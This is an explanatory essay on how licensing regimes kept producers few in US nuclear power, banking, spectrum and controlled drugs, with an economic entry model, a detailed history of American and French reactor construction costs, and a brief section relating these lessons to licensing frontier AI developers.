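# How Licensing Kept Producers Few in Nuclear Power, Banking, Spectrum and Controlled Drugs, and What Carries Over to AI

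## How can a license keep producers few?

A license is a government's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Plumbers and pilots need licenses, and there are many of both, but four other licensed fields had few producers. For decades only a handful of companies built nuclear reactors, a few banks served each American town, a few stations and telephone carriers shared the airwaves in any one city, and a small number of factories made the raw material for opioid medicines. Each field had a regulator and a license meant to prevent some danger.

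An entry restriction is a rule or cost that keeps new producers out of a market, whether or not that was its purpose. A license can restrict entry severely or hardly at all, depending on its conditions. Four kinds of condition matter in these fields.

### The four mechanisms

A number test is a legal test that lets a regulator refuse a qualified applicant because enough producers already exist. An applicant with a clean record and plenty of money can still be refused, and improving its application will not help.

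An exclusive right reserves a resource, such as a frequency in one area, for the license holder, so there can be no more holders than pieces into which the regulator has divided the resource. If an agency divides a band of frequencies into six blocks, at most six companies can operate in that band in one city, and fewer if one company buys several blocks. The agency more or less decides the number of companies when it draws the blocks, even if it never considers what the right number would be.

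Under a production quota, the regulator caps the total yearly output of a substance and divides that total among the manufacturers. The quota doesn't directly limit the number of manufacturers, but a newcomer's share has to come out of the same total. For example, if the cap is 1,000 kilograms and a plant must make 150 to break even, there is room for only six plants.

A compliance cost is fixed if a producer must pay the same amount to meet a rule however much it produces. An applicant that must spend $50 million on safety analysis regardless of sales spends $50 million per machine if it sells one and $500,000 per machine if it sells a hundred. Small producers, and those unsure of their sales, stay out even though no official rejects them.

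Only the number test requires an official to judge how many producers there should be. The other three tests can keep producers just as few without anyone choosing that result, so it is often hard to tell afterwards whether the license was the cause.

### What each regime licenses, and why

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975) licenses commercial reactors. Congress gave it no test for how many licensees there should be. Under the U.S. Code (2018), the Commission issues licenses "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants whose plants will serve a useful purpose and who can meet its safety standards. The main restriction on entry is the fixed cost of proving that a design and a plant meet those standards. The official reason for the standards is the risk of accidents, and they are meant "to protect health and to minimize danger to life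 or property".

A bank needs a charter, from a state or from the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and in practice it also needs insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC must weigh an applicant's future earnings prospects and the "convenience and needs of the community". An official can read either phrase as a reason to refuse a new bank in a town that has enough of them, so this is a loose number test. State limits on branching added something close to an exclusive right over territory. *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* (Kroszner and Strahan, 2014) describes how a charter often tied a bank to one city or county and kept other banks' branches out. Banks were therefore few per town, though the country had thousands. When the states lifted the limits, the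 national total fell sharply while local concentration did not rise. The official reason for restricting entry, according to *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets*, was to insure "against a high rate of failure".

The Federal Communications Commission licenses radio transmitters. Under the U.S. Code, a license gives its holder the use of a channel for a limited period "but not the ownership thereof". Most licenses in broadcasting and mobile telephony are exclusive. The official reason is that two strong transmitters on the same frequency in the same city interfere with each other's signals.

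The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), acting for the Attorney General, registers manufacturers of controlled drugs. The strictest rules apply to schedules I and II, which include heroin and most strong prescription opioids. To guard against diversion, the leakage of drugs from medical and industrial channels into illicit use, the U.S. Code directs the DEA to limit bulk manufacture of these drugs "to a number of establishments" that can supply legitimate needs without interruption "under adequately competitive conditions". Congress gave no figure, and the two aims conflict, since fewer plants would make diversion easier to prevent but could weaken competition. The Code of Federal Regulations does not require the DEA to limit the number of manufacturers to the minimum needed to supply the market. In the case that ended in the DEA's *Denial of Application*, an administrative law judge noted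 agency precedents both for weighing the adequacy of competition and for ignoring it.

Drug makers also work under a production quota. Each year, under the U.S. Code, the agency estimates how much of each substance the country needs for medicine, research, industry, export and reserve stocks, and gives each manufacturer a share. When it cuts the total, it cuts every share in the same proportion. An established maker's share depends partly on its current rate of sales. A newcomer has no sales, so the agency bases its share on what it can reasonably expect to need.

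### How cost alone can set the number

A number test limits how many producers there are. Less obviously, a cost alone can do the same, and a small model shows exactly how.

Suppose n identical firms sell an identical product. The price falls as total output Q rises, following P = a − Q, where a is the price at which nobody buys. Each unit costs c to make, and each firm must also pay a fixed cost F to be in the market. Each firm picks the output q that earns it the most profit, taking its rivals' output as given. Economists call this Cournot competition.

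A firm's profit is (a − c − Q)q − F. One more unit brings in the margin a − c − Q, but it also lowers the price of the q units that the firm already sells, so the firm expands until a − c − Q = q. All n firms do the same, which means that Q = nq and q = (a − c)/(n + 1). The margin per unit is that same amount, so each firm earns ((a − c)/(n + 1))² before it pays F. New firms enter as long as this sum is larger than F. Entry stops when the two are equal:

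n = (a − c)/√F − 1

Take a − c = 12 and raise the fixed cost from 1 to 4 to 16.

| Fixed cost F | Firms that enter | Total output | Price above unit cost | Number of firms with the highest total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The market goes from eleven firms to two, even though no regulator has refused anyone a license. Buyers pay higher prices, because the margin over unit cost rises from 1 to 4. The number of firms depends on demand as well as cost. If a − c doubles to 24, a fixed cost of 16 leaves room for five firms instead of two. Lower demand leaves room for fewer firms, so when producers disappear after a new rule takes effect, the cause may be the rule or a fall in demand, and the number of producers alone cannot show which.

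The last column comes from a result in Mankiw and Whinston (1986). *Free entry and social inefficiency* shows that when firms sell the same product at a price above marginal cost, free entry tends to bring in more firms than would maximize total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and firms. Part of what a new firm earns is business taken from existing firms, which is income for the entrant but no gain to society, and every entrant pays the set-up cost again. In the paper's version of this market, seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. Mankiw and Whinston concluded that a government could improve matters with an entry tax such as a licensing fee.

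However, a fee and a compliance cost can reduce entry equally but affect total surplus differently. In the first row, the fixed cost is 1, eleven firms enter and total surplus is 60.5. If each firm must also pay the treasury a fee of 3, five firms enter and surplus rises to 65, because the fee is only a transfer. If the 3 is instead a cost of testing and documentation, five firms still enter, but surplus falls to 50, because the firms have used up real resources. The rule must then prevent harm worth at least 10.5 to make up for the lost surplus. It may well do so, but the case for it then rests on the harm it prevents, because the argument about excessive entry doesn't support it.

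The model leaves out a good deal. Its firms are identical, so it cannot show which of them a rule drives out. It covers a single period, with no growth or learning from experience. F is a known sum, whereas much of the burden of a real license is delay and doubt about the outcome. One study found that the cost of federal review, including delay, made natural gas prices 5 to 6 percent higher in interstate commerce than within states. The products are also identical, which matters for the result about excessive entry because Mankiw and Whinston found that free entry can bring in too few firms when buyers value variety. Most importantly, the model includes no explosions, failures or leaks, so paying F does not improve safety. The model shows how a cost can reduce the number of producers, but not whether those that remain behave better.

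### What a scarce license is worth

A license can be worth much more in one market than in another, even if both have two producers. In the example, when F = 16, each of the two firms earns 16 before the fixed cost and nothing after it. If F = 1 and a regulator uses a number test to stop at two firms, each still earns 16 before the fixed cost but keeps 15. That 15 is a scarcity rent, a profit that exists only because a rule keeps others out. Number tests, exclusive rights and quotas can all create scarcity rents. Compliance costs mostly do not, because they use up the profits they protect, though some profit can remain when the market has room for two firms and almost enough for three. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* puts the most that two such firms can keep together at 39 percent of a monopolist's profit. For ten firms, the figure is about 5 percent.

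On one view, a scarcity rent makes producers careful, because a firm that will lose its license after a disaster has more to lose if the license is valuable. Suppose that skipping a safety measure saves 2 a year but carries a one-in-ten yearly chance of losing the license. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a license that yields 15 a year forever is worth 150 today, so the shortcut saves 2 a year at an expected yearly loss of about 15. If the license yielded nothing, the firm would gain by taking the shortcut. In banking, this stake is called charter value. The argument holds only if the regulator will really take the license away and the holder expects the rent to last. If the government cannot risk closing a producer, that producer has no fear of losing its rent, so the rent does not make it careful.

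The opposing view is that firms spend the rent on politics, or spend on politics in the hope of getting it. The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which benefits from it most. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Stigler's best point is that an industry has reason to prefer limits on entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938, and that the FDIC had used its power over insurance to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. The number of licensed trucking carriers fell for decades, even though freight grew enormously and there were more than 5,000 applications for new certificates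 a year.

Stigler argued that industries do not get all the regulation they want. Limiting entry depends on observability, or how easily a regulator can detect the activity, and would be hard in a trade such as domestic service. Politics also favors small firms. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* presents a formal model in which the costs of political action limit how much the winners can gain. Governments can also benefit from keeping producers few. Kroszner and Strahan trace the American limits on bank charters partly to state governments' reliance on income from charter fees, bank taxes and bank shares. In the first third of the nineteenth century, banks supplied more than a tenth of revenue in a dozen states.

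Both views can be true, since a bank can lend prudently and lobby hard in the same year. Stigler's 60 percent does not show whether the motives were public or private, because an agency that only wanted to prevent bank failures would also have turned new banks away. According to *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, the economist Andrei Shleifer holds that the growth of regulation in the twentieth century was an efficient way of controlling business. To tell the two accounts apart, we would need evidence on whether protected producers were safer and on who fought to keep the protection once the danger had passed.

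### Why the question comes up for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and raised licensing as one way to enforce them. It suggested training compute as a starting point for identifying these models. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The paper also raised the concern that models could spread beyond anyone's control. This is clearest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models. Some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such a license could cover. Their involvement is relevant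 to Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, although most of the co-authors worked elsewhere and the paper warns against overregulation.

A licensing regime for AI might leave few frontier developers, by design or because compliance is expensive, and people disagree about whether that would be good. Some argue that fewer developers would race less, because a company with ten close rivals falls behind if it spends six months on testing, while two or three companies could watch one another and agree to wait. Others answer that two rivals can race as hard as ten. They add that a few firms would hold a great deal of economic and political power, a flaw in one model would reach a large share of users, and fewer outsiders would be able to check the developers' safety claims.

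## Did licensing drive reactor makers out of the US market?

In the mid-1960s, an American electric utility could buy a nuclear reactor from several makers, known in the industry as vendors. Westinghouse, General Electric (GE), Combustion Engineering, and Babcock and Wilcox sold light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and makes steam. General Atomics sold a gas-cooled reactor. No American utility ordered a reactor from any of them between 1979 and 1990.

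No rule capped the number of reactor vendors. Utilities held the licenses to build and run plants, so licensing affected vendors mostly through their customers, by making plants more expensive, slower to finish or less certain to open. Whether licensing drove vendors out therefore depends on why utilities stopped buying reactors.

### The turnkey plants

By 1962 engineers had shown that light-water reactors worked, but the small plants the Atomic Energy Commission had helped pay for could not compete with coal. Larger plants promised cheaper power, but utilities did not want to bear the risk of building them. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) describes how the vendors took on that risk with "turnkey" contracts, under which the vendor designed the whole plant, built it, took it through licensing and handed it over at a fixed price.

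Westinghouse sold two such plants, with a federal subsidy, at about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, when coal plants cost $110 to $160. In December 1963 GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt with no subsidy, which made nuclear power cheaper than coal at that site. Vendors sold thirteen turnkey plants in all before GE withdrew the offer in June 1966, and Westinghouse stopped at about the same time.

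The prices were far below the vendors' costs. Utilities reported paying $1.25 billion for the thirteen plants, while a cost model prepared for the Atomic Energy Commission puts the vendors' spending at about $2.33 billion. On those figures, GE lost about $608 million and Westinghouse $471 million. Montgomery and Quirk call the estimates educated guesses, but executives of the two companies also put their joint losses at around $1 billion.

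Both companies stayed in the business despite these losses and went on to sell more reactors than their rivals. The low prices did more harm to later buyers. Utilities based their estimates for non-turnkey plants on the turnkey prices, so they committed to reactors expecting costs that no one had ever achieved. Plants ordered in 1966 had an average initial estimate of $125 per kilowatt, and those finished by the start of 1977 had cost about $240. For plants ordered in 1968, the figures were $155 and $460.

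### Orders and cancellations

Orders came in two waves, and the second ended abruptly. The table's counts through 1971 come from Montgomery and Quirk, and the later ones come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistical agency.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | |
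| 1966 | 21 | 0 | GE ends turnkey offers (June) |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 | |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 | |
| 1970 | 15 | 1 | |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 | Calvert Cliffs ruling |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | Arab oil embargo |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission opens |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | Three Mile Island accident (March) |
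| 1980 | 0 | 16 | |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | |

Counts of reactor orders and cancellations differ by a few units in most years, but both sources show the same overall pattern. Montgomery and Quirk, for example, count 37 orders and five cancellations for 1973. From the 1950s to the end of 1982, utilities ordered 251 reactors and canceled 100 of them, after spending about $10 billion on the canceled ones. Cancellations continued after that. The NRC's list *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* includes Cherokee 1 in South Carolina, which Duke Power gave up in 1983 after spending more than $500 million. Even so, many plants opened. The General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, reported in 1989 that 110 plants had operating licenses by the end of 1988.

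### The two-step license

A utility needed a construction permit and later an operating license. For the permit, the regulator's staff and a committee of outside experts reviewed the design before a licensing board held a hearing. After several years of building, when the work had gone far enough to settle the final design, the utility applied for the operating license and went through a second review.

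This arrangement was risky for utilities because the rules could change between the two steps. The regulator could apply a new standard to a half-built plant, and the utility then had to tear out finished work or add equipment where there was no room for it. The utility also had to spend most of the money without any assurance that it would be allowed to run the plant. Later reforms tried to remove this risk by letting a utility obtain both approvals before construction.

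Construction permits began taking longer before most of the new rules arrived. Montgomery and Quirk found that utilities applying for a permit in 1966 waited about 12 months on average, and those applying in 1970 waited about 38. Opposition from intervenors, the environmental groups, states and towns that raised objections at hearings, may explain some of the delay, but uncontested applications also slowed, from 9 months to 28. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff could not keep up with the flood of applications after 1966. Factories also fell behind. A trade magazine's 1970 list of reasons for late plants included labor trouble at 28 plants, licensing delays at 25 and late pressure vessels at 21.

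In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act required the Commission to weigh a plant's full environmental effects, and the alternatives to it, before granting a license. The Commission applied the ruling to every plant not yet in operation. By October 1972, according to the same magazine, this had delayed construction at 48 plants. Safety rules were also growing. A 1971 review of emergency cooling systems added about $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor, and a Commission study estimated that safety and environmental changes made between 1971 and 1973 added about $90 million to the cost of a large plant.

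Congress then split up the Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which only regulates, opened in January 1975. Four years later a reactor built by Babcock and Wilcox partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC then issued no operating licenses for ten months, required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant, and added standards as it studied the accident.

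State governments had a power closer to a number test. Many of them required a utility to obtain a certificate of convenience and necessity, which officials could refuse if forecasts showed too little demand for another plant. Wisconsin's regulators refused one for the Tyrone 1 reactor because they were not convinced that customers in the state needed it. Such refusals ended six of the 100 canceled units. They limited the number of plants but did not favor some reactor makers over others.

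### What the cost studies can attribute to regulation

If licensing drove utilities away, it did so mainly by raising the cost of a plant. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars and including financing, their average cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun eight years later.

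The analysts separated the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night, from costs that depend on time, such as interest. The overnight cost accounted for about three quarters of the increase. Later plants took more labor, material and equipment, so delay itself was not the main cause of the increase.

The analysts then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to look for reasons why costs had risen. They found that overnight cost rose by about 9 percent for each year later that construction started. That rate would double the cost over eight years, but the actual overnight cost almost quadrupled, from $623 to $2,346 per kilowatt. They used the start date as a proxy for the rules then in force, because every measure of regulation rose so steadily that they could not separate its effect from that of time.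 The 9 percent therefore also includes the effect of anything else that changed from year to year, minus any savings from what the industry learned through experience.

Plants that took longer to build also cost more, with each extra 1 percent of construction time associated with 1.2 percent more overnight cost. The analysts suspected that slow projects were more likely to run into new rules and also suffered from idle workers and low morale, but the data could not show how much each mattered. An earlier statistical study by Irvin Bupp found nearly the reverse. Time spent in licensing raised costs, and time on the building site made no significant difference. The two studies cover different sets of plants, and their disagreement is a reason to be careful with either result.

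Utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35 percent less than utilities that hired an outside firm to do it, even though both groups faced the same federal rules. The utilities that managed their own projects may have been more capable to begin with, so switching managers might not have saved the others 35 percent. Still, the gap shows that performance could vary widely under the same rules.

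In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues used federal data that broke the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. That figure shows only which accounts grew, though people sometimes read it as the share due to regulation. In 1988, the compilers of the data listed new safety rules, utilities' reactions to those rules, repeated redesign and poor morale as likely causes, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

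To get closer to causes, the researchers modeled one component, the containment building, a thick steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to direct interference from on-site safety work, such as inspections that interrupted construction. This figure has limited use for the history of the vendors. Four fifths of the increase came after 1987, mostly from a new design with thicker walls, and direct spending on the containment made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in the earlier years. Safety rules also affected other categories in the model, including research and development, so the 30 percent does not cover the full effect of regulation, even on the containment.

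The same study has the clearest evidence that Three Mile Island raised costs. The amount of steel and concrete each worker installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. Over the whole period studied, it fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally. But management was also partly to blame. Interviews with workers suggested they were unproductive for about three quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials were missing, crews got in each other's way, or work areas were too crowded.

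Other studies are better at ruling out explanations than at measuring the effect of rules. Koomey and Hultman, whose work Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, found that American costs rose both before and after Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the trend. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder increases in several of them than in the United States. Rising costs were therefore not inevitable, but regulators, utilities and builders all differed between countries, and the comparison can't isolate their separate effects. Montgomery and Quirk gave licensing the largest role, concluding that shortages of labor, equipment and regulatory staff explained most cost increases before 1970 and that licensing changes brought about by intervenors were the main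 cause afterwards. They relied on a narrative history because they thought the data too poor for elaborate statistics.

### The other things that went wrong

Slowing growth in demand was the largest of the other problems. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, regional forecasters mostly expected peak electricity use to grow by 7 percent a year or more, which would double the need for power plants in ten years. They kept lowering their forecasts after the 1973 oil embargo raised energy prices, and by 1982 most expected about 3 percent, which adds only a third in ten years. Montgomery and Quirk count 46 nuclear units in operation at the end of 1974 and 141 more between application and full operation. A utility that already had plants on order and expected slower growth had no reason to order another.

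The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for all 100 cancellations, using state regulators' written decisions for the expensive ones and asking the utilities about the rest. The reasons included lower demand forecasts for 52 units, financing for 44 and regulatory changes or uncertainty for 38. Regulation was never the only reason, but financing was for five cancellations. These counts are a rough guide, since most cancellations had several causes and a utility that hoped to recover its losses through higher electricity rates had reason to name causes beyond its control. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) covered all kinds of power plants and likewise listed the fall in demand growth first, with slow regulation third.

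The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, could raise money much more easily than private utilities, so lack of finance can't explain why it canceled four reactors in 1982. It canceled them because lower forecasts of electricity demand had pushed the need for them too far into the future. Two of the four were at Phipps Bend in Tennessee, where TVA had spent $1.2 billion.

Falling demand cannot fully explain the nuclear cancellations, because demand fell for coal plants too. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities canceled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, but only 39 coal, oil and gas units with about 23,000 megawatts. Utilities canceled nuclear plants first because they cost more, took longer to build and had less predictable costs, and licensing contributed to all three problems.

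Rising interest rates made these disadvantages worse. New bonds from utilities with an A credit rating paid 4.7 percent in 1965 and 13.4 percent in 1980. Utility shares fell from 2.3 times book value to 0.7 times, so selling new shares hurt existing owners. At 13 percent, a one-year delay to a plant on which a utility has already spent $1 billion adds about $130 million in interest. Licensing delays therefore cost far more in 1980 than they would have in 1965. However, inflation exceeded the interest rate on reactor loans in five of the years from 1971 to 1981, so interest mattered less in real terms than these figures suggest.

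The industry also built its plants as individual projects. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), lists reactors under construction or on order in 1981. The four light-water vendors accounted for 107 of these units, in 28 different pairings of vendor and engineering firm, an average of fewer than four units per pairing. Many of the buyers were also beginners. The 110 plants with licenses in 1988 belonged to 64 utilities.

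Standard designs might not have been enough to bring costs down. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined four reactor models, each with at least 8,000 megawatts built, and found that costs rose over time for all four. For three of them, the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor still differed in the rest of their design, and changing rules affected all of them, so the result doesn't show that a series of identical plants would have become more expensive.

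Vendors and utilities also increased the size of reactors too quickly. A typical order grew from about 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s to 1,000 or more a decade later. According to the Energy Information Administration, a plant 25 percent larger should have cost 12 percent less per kilowatt. But larger plants took 18 percent longer to build, and the delay was associated with a 22 percent increase in cost, which more than offset the saving.

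### Did the cancellations follow the rules?

Reactor orders rose after Calvert Cliffs changed the licensing rules, which suggests that the new rules did not drive utilities away. Utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 41 in 1973, the highest totals on record, even though their cost estimates for new plants had more than doubled since 1968. Concerns about air pollution rules and rising coal prices made nuclear power look better by comparison.

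Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975. The NRC opened in January 1975, but it took over its predecessor's rules, and utilities had already begun to cut back. A trade magazine estimated in October 1974 that 36 percent of nuclear units under construction had fallen behind schedule that year, mostly because utilities had chosen to slow the work. The drop in orders fits the sudden fall in expected demand better than it fits a gradual buildup of rules.

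Three Mile Island came too late to explain the loss of orders. Utilities had placed their last order in 1978, and 52 of the 100 cancellations from 1972 to 1982 had happened by the end of that year. The accident may have had more effect on plants already under way. None of the units canceled from 1972 to 1979 had started construction, but 18 of the 40 canceled from 1980 to 1982 had. Interest rates were also at their highest in those three years, so the new safety rules can't account for all of the later cancellations.

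A good objection to this reasoning is that rules take years to affect costs. Changes made between 1971 and 1973 raised the cost of plants that opened later, and utilities learned about the increase only when the bills arrived. The average cost of completed plants rose from about $300 per kilowatt in 1974 to $425 in 1975 and $560 in 1976. Rules could therefore have discouraged orders in 1975 even though they changed little that year. The timing makes licensing an unlikely trigger for the collapse, but doesn't show that it was unimportant.

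### What became of the vendors

General Atomics left first, but not because of a licensing decision. It went back on its contracts to supply gas-cooled reactors, which ended four orders in 1975. The four light-water vendors were all still in business in 1984, six years after the last order. By then, according to *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, closures had cut the country's capacity to supply nuclear plants by about two thirds. The vendors stayed in business through refueling, repairs and modifications. The rules that followed Three Mile Island created some of this work, but they also discouraged new orders.

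GE and Westinghouse kept designing reactors through joint ventures with Japanese companies. Foreign companies took over the other two makers' reactor businesses around 1990. The Swiss-Swedish group ABB bought Combustion Engineering, and the French company Framatome took over Babcock and Wilcox's commercial reactor business in stages.

Licensing had a more direct effect on the companies that made valves, pumps and other parts. Many of them held an "N-stamp", a certificate from an engineering society showing that a manufacturer met certain NRC quality requirements. The NRC did not require the stamp, but some states did. Keeping one cost between $25,000 and $150,000 a year, mostly for paperwork and the staff to do it. Many smaller companies decided they could not justify this fixed cost without new nuclear orders. One supplier told OTA's researchers that he charged $4,000 for a stamped version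 of a $300 valve. The number of American companies with a stamp fell by 15 to 20 percent in the few years after 1979, and OTA expected a much faster decline as orders ran out.

### How much licensing explains

No study isolates the share of rising costs that came from regulation. If regulation caused all of the 9 percent annual increase in the Energy Information Administration's analysis, it would account for about half of the proportional rise in overnight costs. Some of that 9 percent must have had other causes, but rule changes must also have caused some of the cost of long construction periods. About half is a reasonable guess, though the evidence would also fit a third or two thirds.

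Licensing accounts for a smaller share of the lost orders. Even with the rules and costs of 1970, utilities with 141 units in the pipeline and a much lower growth forecast would have stopped ordering for several years. Licensing probably had more effect on which plants they abandoned and on whether they ordered again. By 1982 the government expected new nuclear plants to have a significant cost advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states, and in 1984 OTA described nuclear power as an option that no utility would seriously consider. Vendors had survived a dip in orders in 1969 because their customers came back. In the 1980s customers didn't come back because new plants were too expensive and too uncertain, and licensing was a large part of the reason.

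## Did France do better with one reactor maker?

While American utilities were canceling orders with four light-water vendors, France was building dozens of reactors from one, Framatome. The state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF) bought them all. France built faster than the United States, and its costs rose much less. But it also used a standard design and had a state-backed buyer, so having a single vendor may not explain the difference.

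### How Framatome became the only maker

France did not use a government license to keep other makers out. In the 1960s the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), the state's nuclear research agency, promoted a French reactor that used graphite and gas. EDF wanted larger American designs, and in 1970 it won the argument. Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009) describes how EDF at first tried to keep its suppliers competing. EDF ordered six pressurized-water reactors under license from Westinghouse and two boiling-water reactors under license from GE. These licenses were contracts to use another company's design, not government permits.

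In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a plan to order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. France then had only about 3 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. By 1976 EDF had dropped the boiling-water design. Framatome, which built the Westinghouse type, had already opened two large factories, and the CEA became one of its shareholders.

The state had therefore chosen the producer by deciding what to buy, and licensing followed. The safety regulators either sat inside the government or answered to the CEA, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted independently of government and industry. France created an independent safety authority, the ASN, in 2006.

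EDF ordered reactors in batches and managed their construction itself. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company for most of this period, recalled that when an engineer suggested an improvement, the answer was "put it on file, this will be for the next series". EDF built 58 pressurized-water reactors this way, 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 and four of 1,450.

### Build times and costs

French reactors took 76 months to build on average, compared with 108 in a large American sample. Build times hardly increased over the first 34 French reactors, but later designs took much longer, as the table shows.

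The table also gives costs in francs and in euros. The franc costs come from Grubler (2012), *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*. The euro costs are averages of figures that the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, published in 2012. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) lists those figures for 29 pairs of reactors.

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Average build time (months) | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kW) | Audit court's figure (2010 euros per kW) |
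|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 4,900 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 5,500 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 6,500 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 6,900 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 8,400 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,440 |

The P4 reactors still followed a Westinghouse design. For the P'4 series, EDF and Framatome replaced parts of that design with French ones, and the N4 was a new French design. The N4 reactors cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as the first series by Grubler's figures, and about 65 percent more by the audit court's.

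American costs rose far more on any of these measures. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) puts the American increase at about 14 times, from the cheapest reactor, finished in 1972, to the most expensive, finished in 1989. French costs rose about 2.4 times between 1980 and 2000.

### Why the French estimates differ

Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he estimated them by dividing EDF's total construction spending for each year among the reactors under way, using typical patterns of spending over a project. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and his central estimate in 2009 was that the last reactors cost 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the earliest. He published the work in 2010 as *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up: A case of negative learning by doing*. His 2012 estimate, which left out the most expensive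 reactor, Civaux 2, was closer to three times.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that the cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of only 1.5, partly because they compared the first pair of reactors with the last, at Civaux. The pair at Chooz, finished two years earlier to the same design, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as the first pair.

Grubler's spending totals also include interest during construction, which adds most to the reactors that took longest to build. The audit court's figures for each pair are overnight costs, which exclude interest. According to Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, the court's figures also omit about €10 billion of engineering and pre-operating costs, or 14 percent of the total. Grubler was defending his own estimate, but the figures do omit these costs. Adding them would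 make the increase steeper only if they fell mainly on later reactors.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel arrived at 2.4 times by adding engineering costs they obtained from EDF. That is probably the best figure available for overnight costs, though it relies on the company's own accounts.

The audit figures also weaken Grubler's claim that part of the increase came from the changes that made the P'4 series more French. His estimates rise by about a fifth from P4 to P'4, but the audit court's average falls slightly.

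### What EDF learned by repeating a design

If building the same thing repeatedly makes it cheaper, the effect should appear in the French program. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque looked for it but had only 29 pairs of reactors. Reactor size, total experience and build time rose together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. The researchers instead used principal component regression, which merges variables that move together into a few combinations before estimating effects.

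Each reactor that EDF had already finished was associated with a cost about 1.2 percent higher for a new one. Each earlier reactor of the same size was associated with a cost 0.5 percent lower, and each of the same type with a further 0.6 percent reduction. One more reactor of the same type adds to all three counts, so the effects nearly cancel. On these estimates, repetition kept costs about level, while moving to larger reactors raised them. The evidence for learning is also weak, because the ordinary regression gave the same 0.6 percent estimate, but it was not statistically significant.

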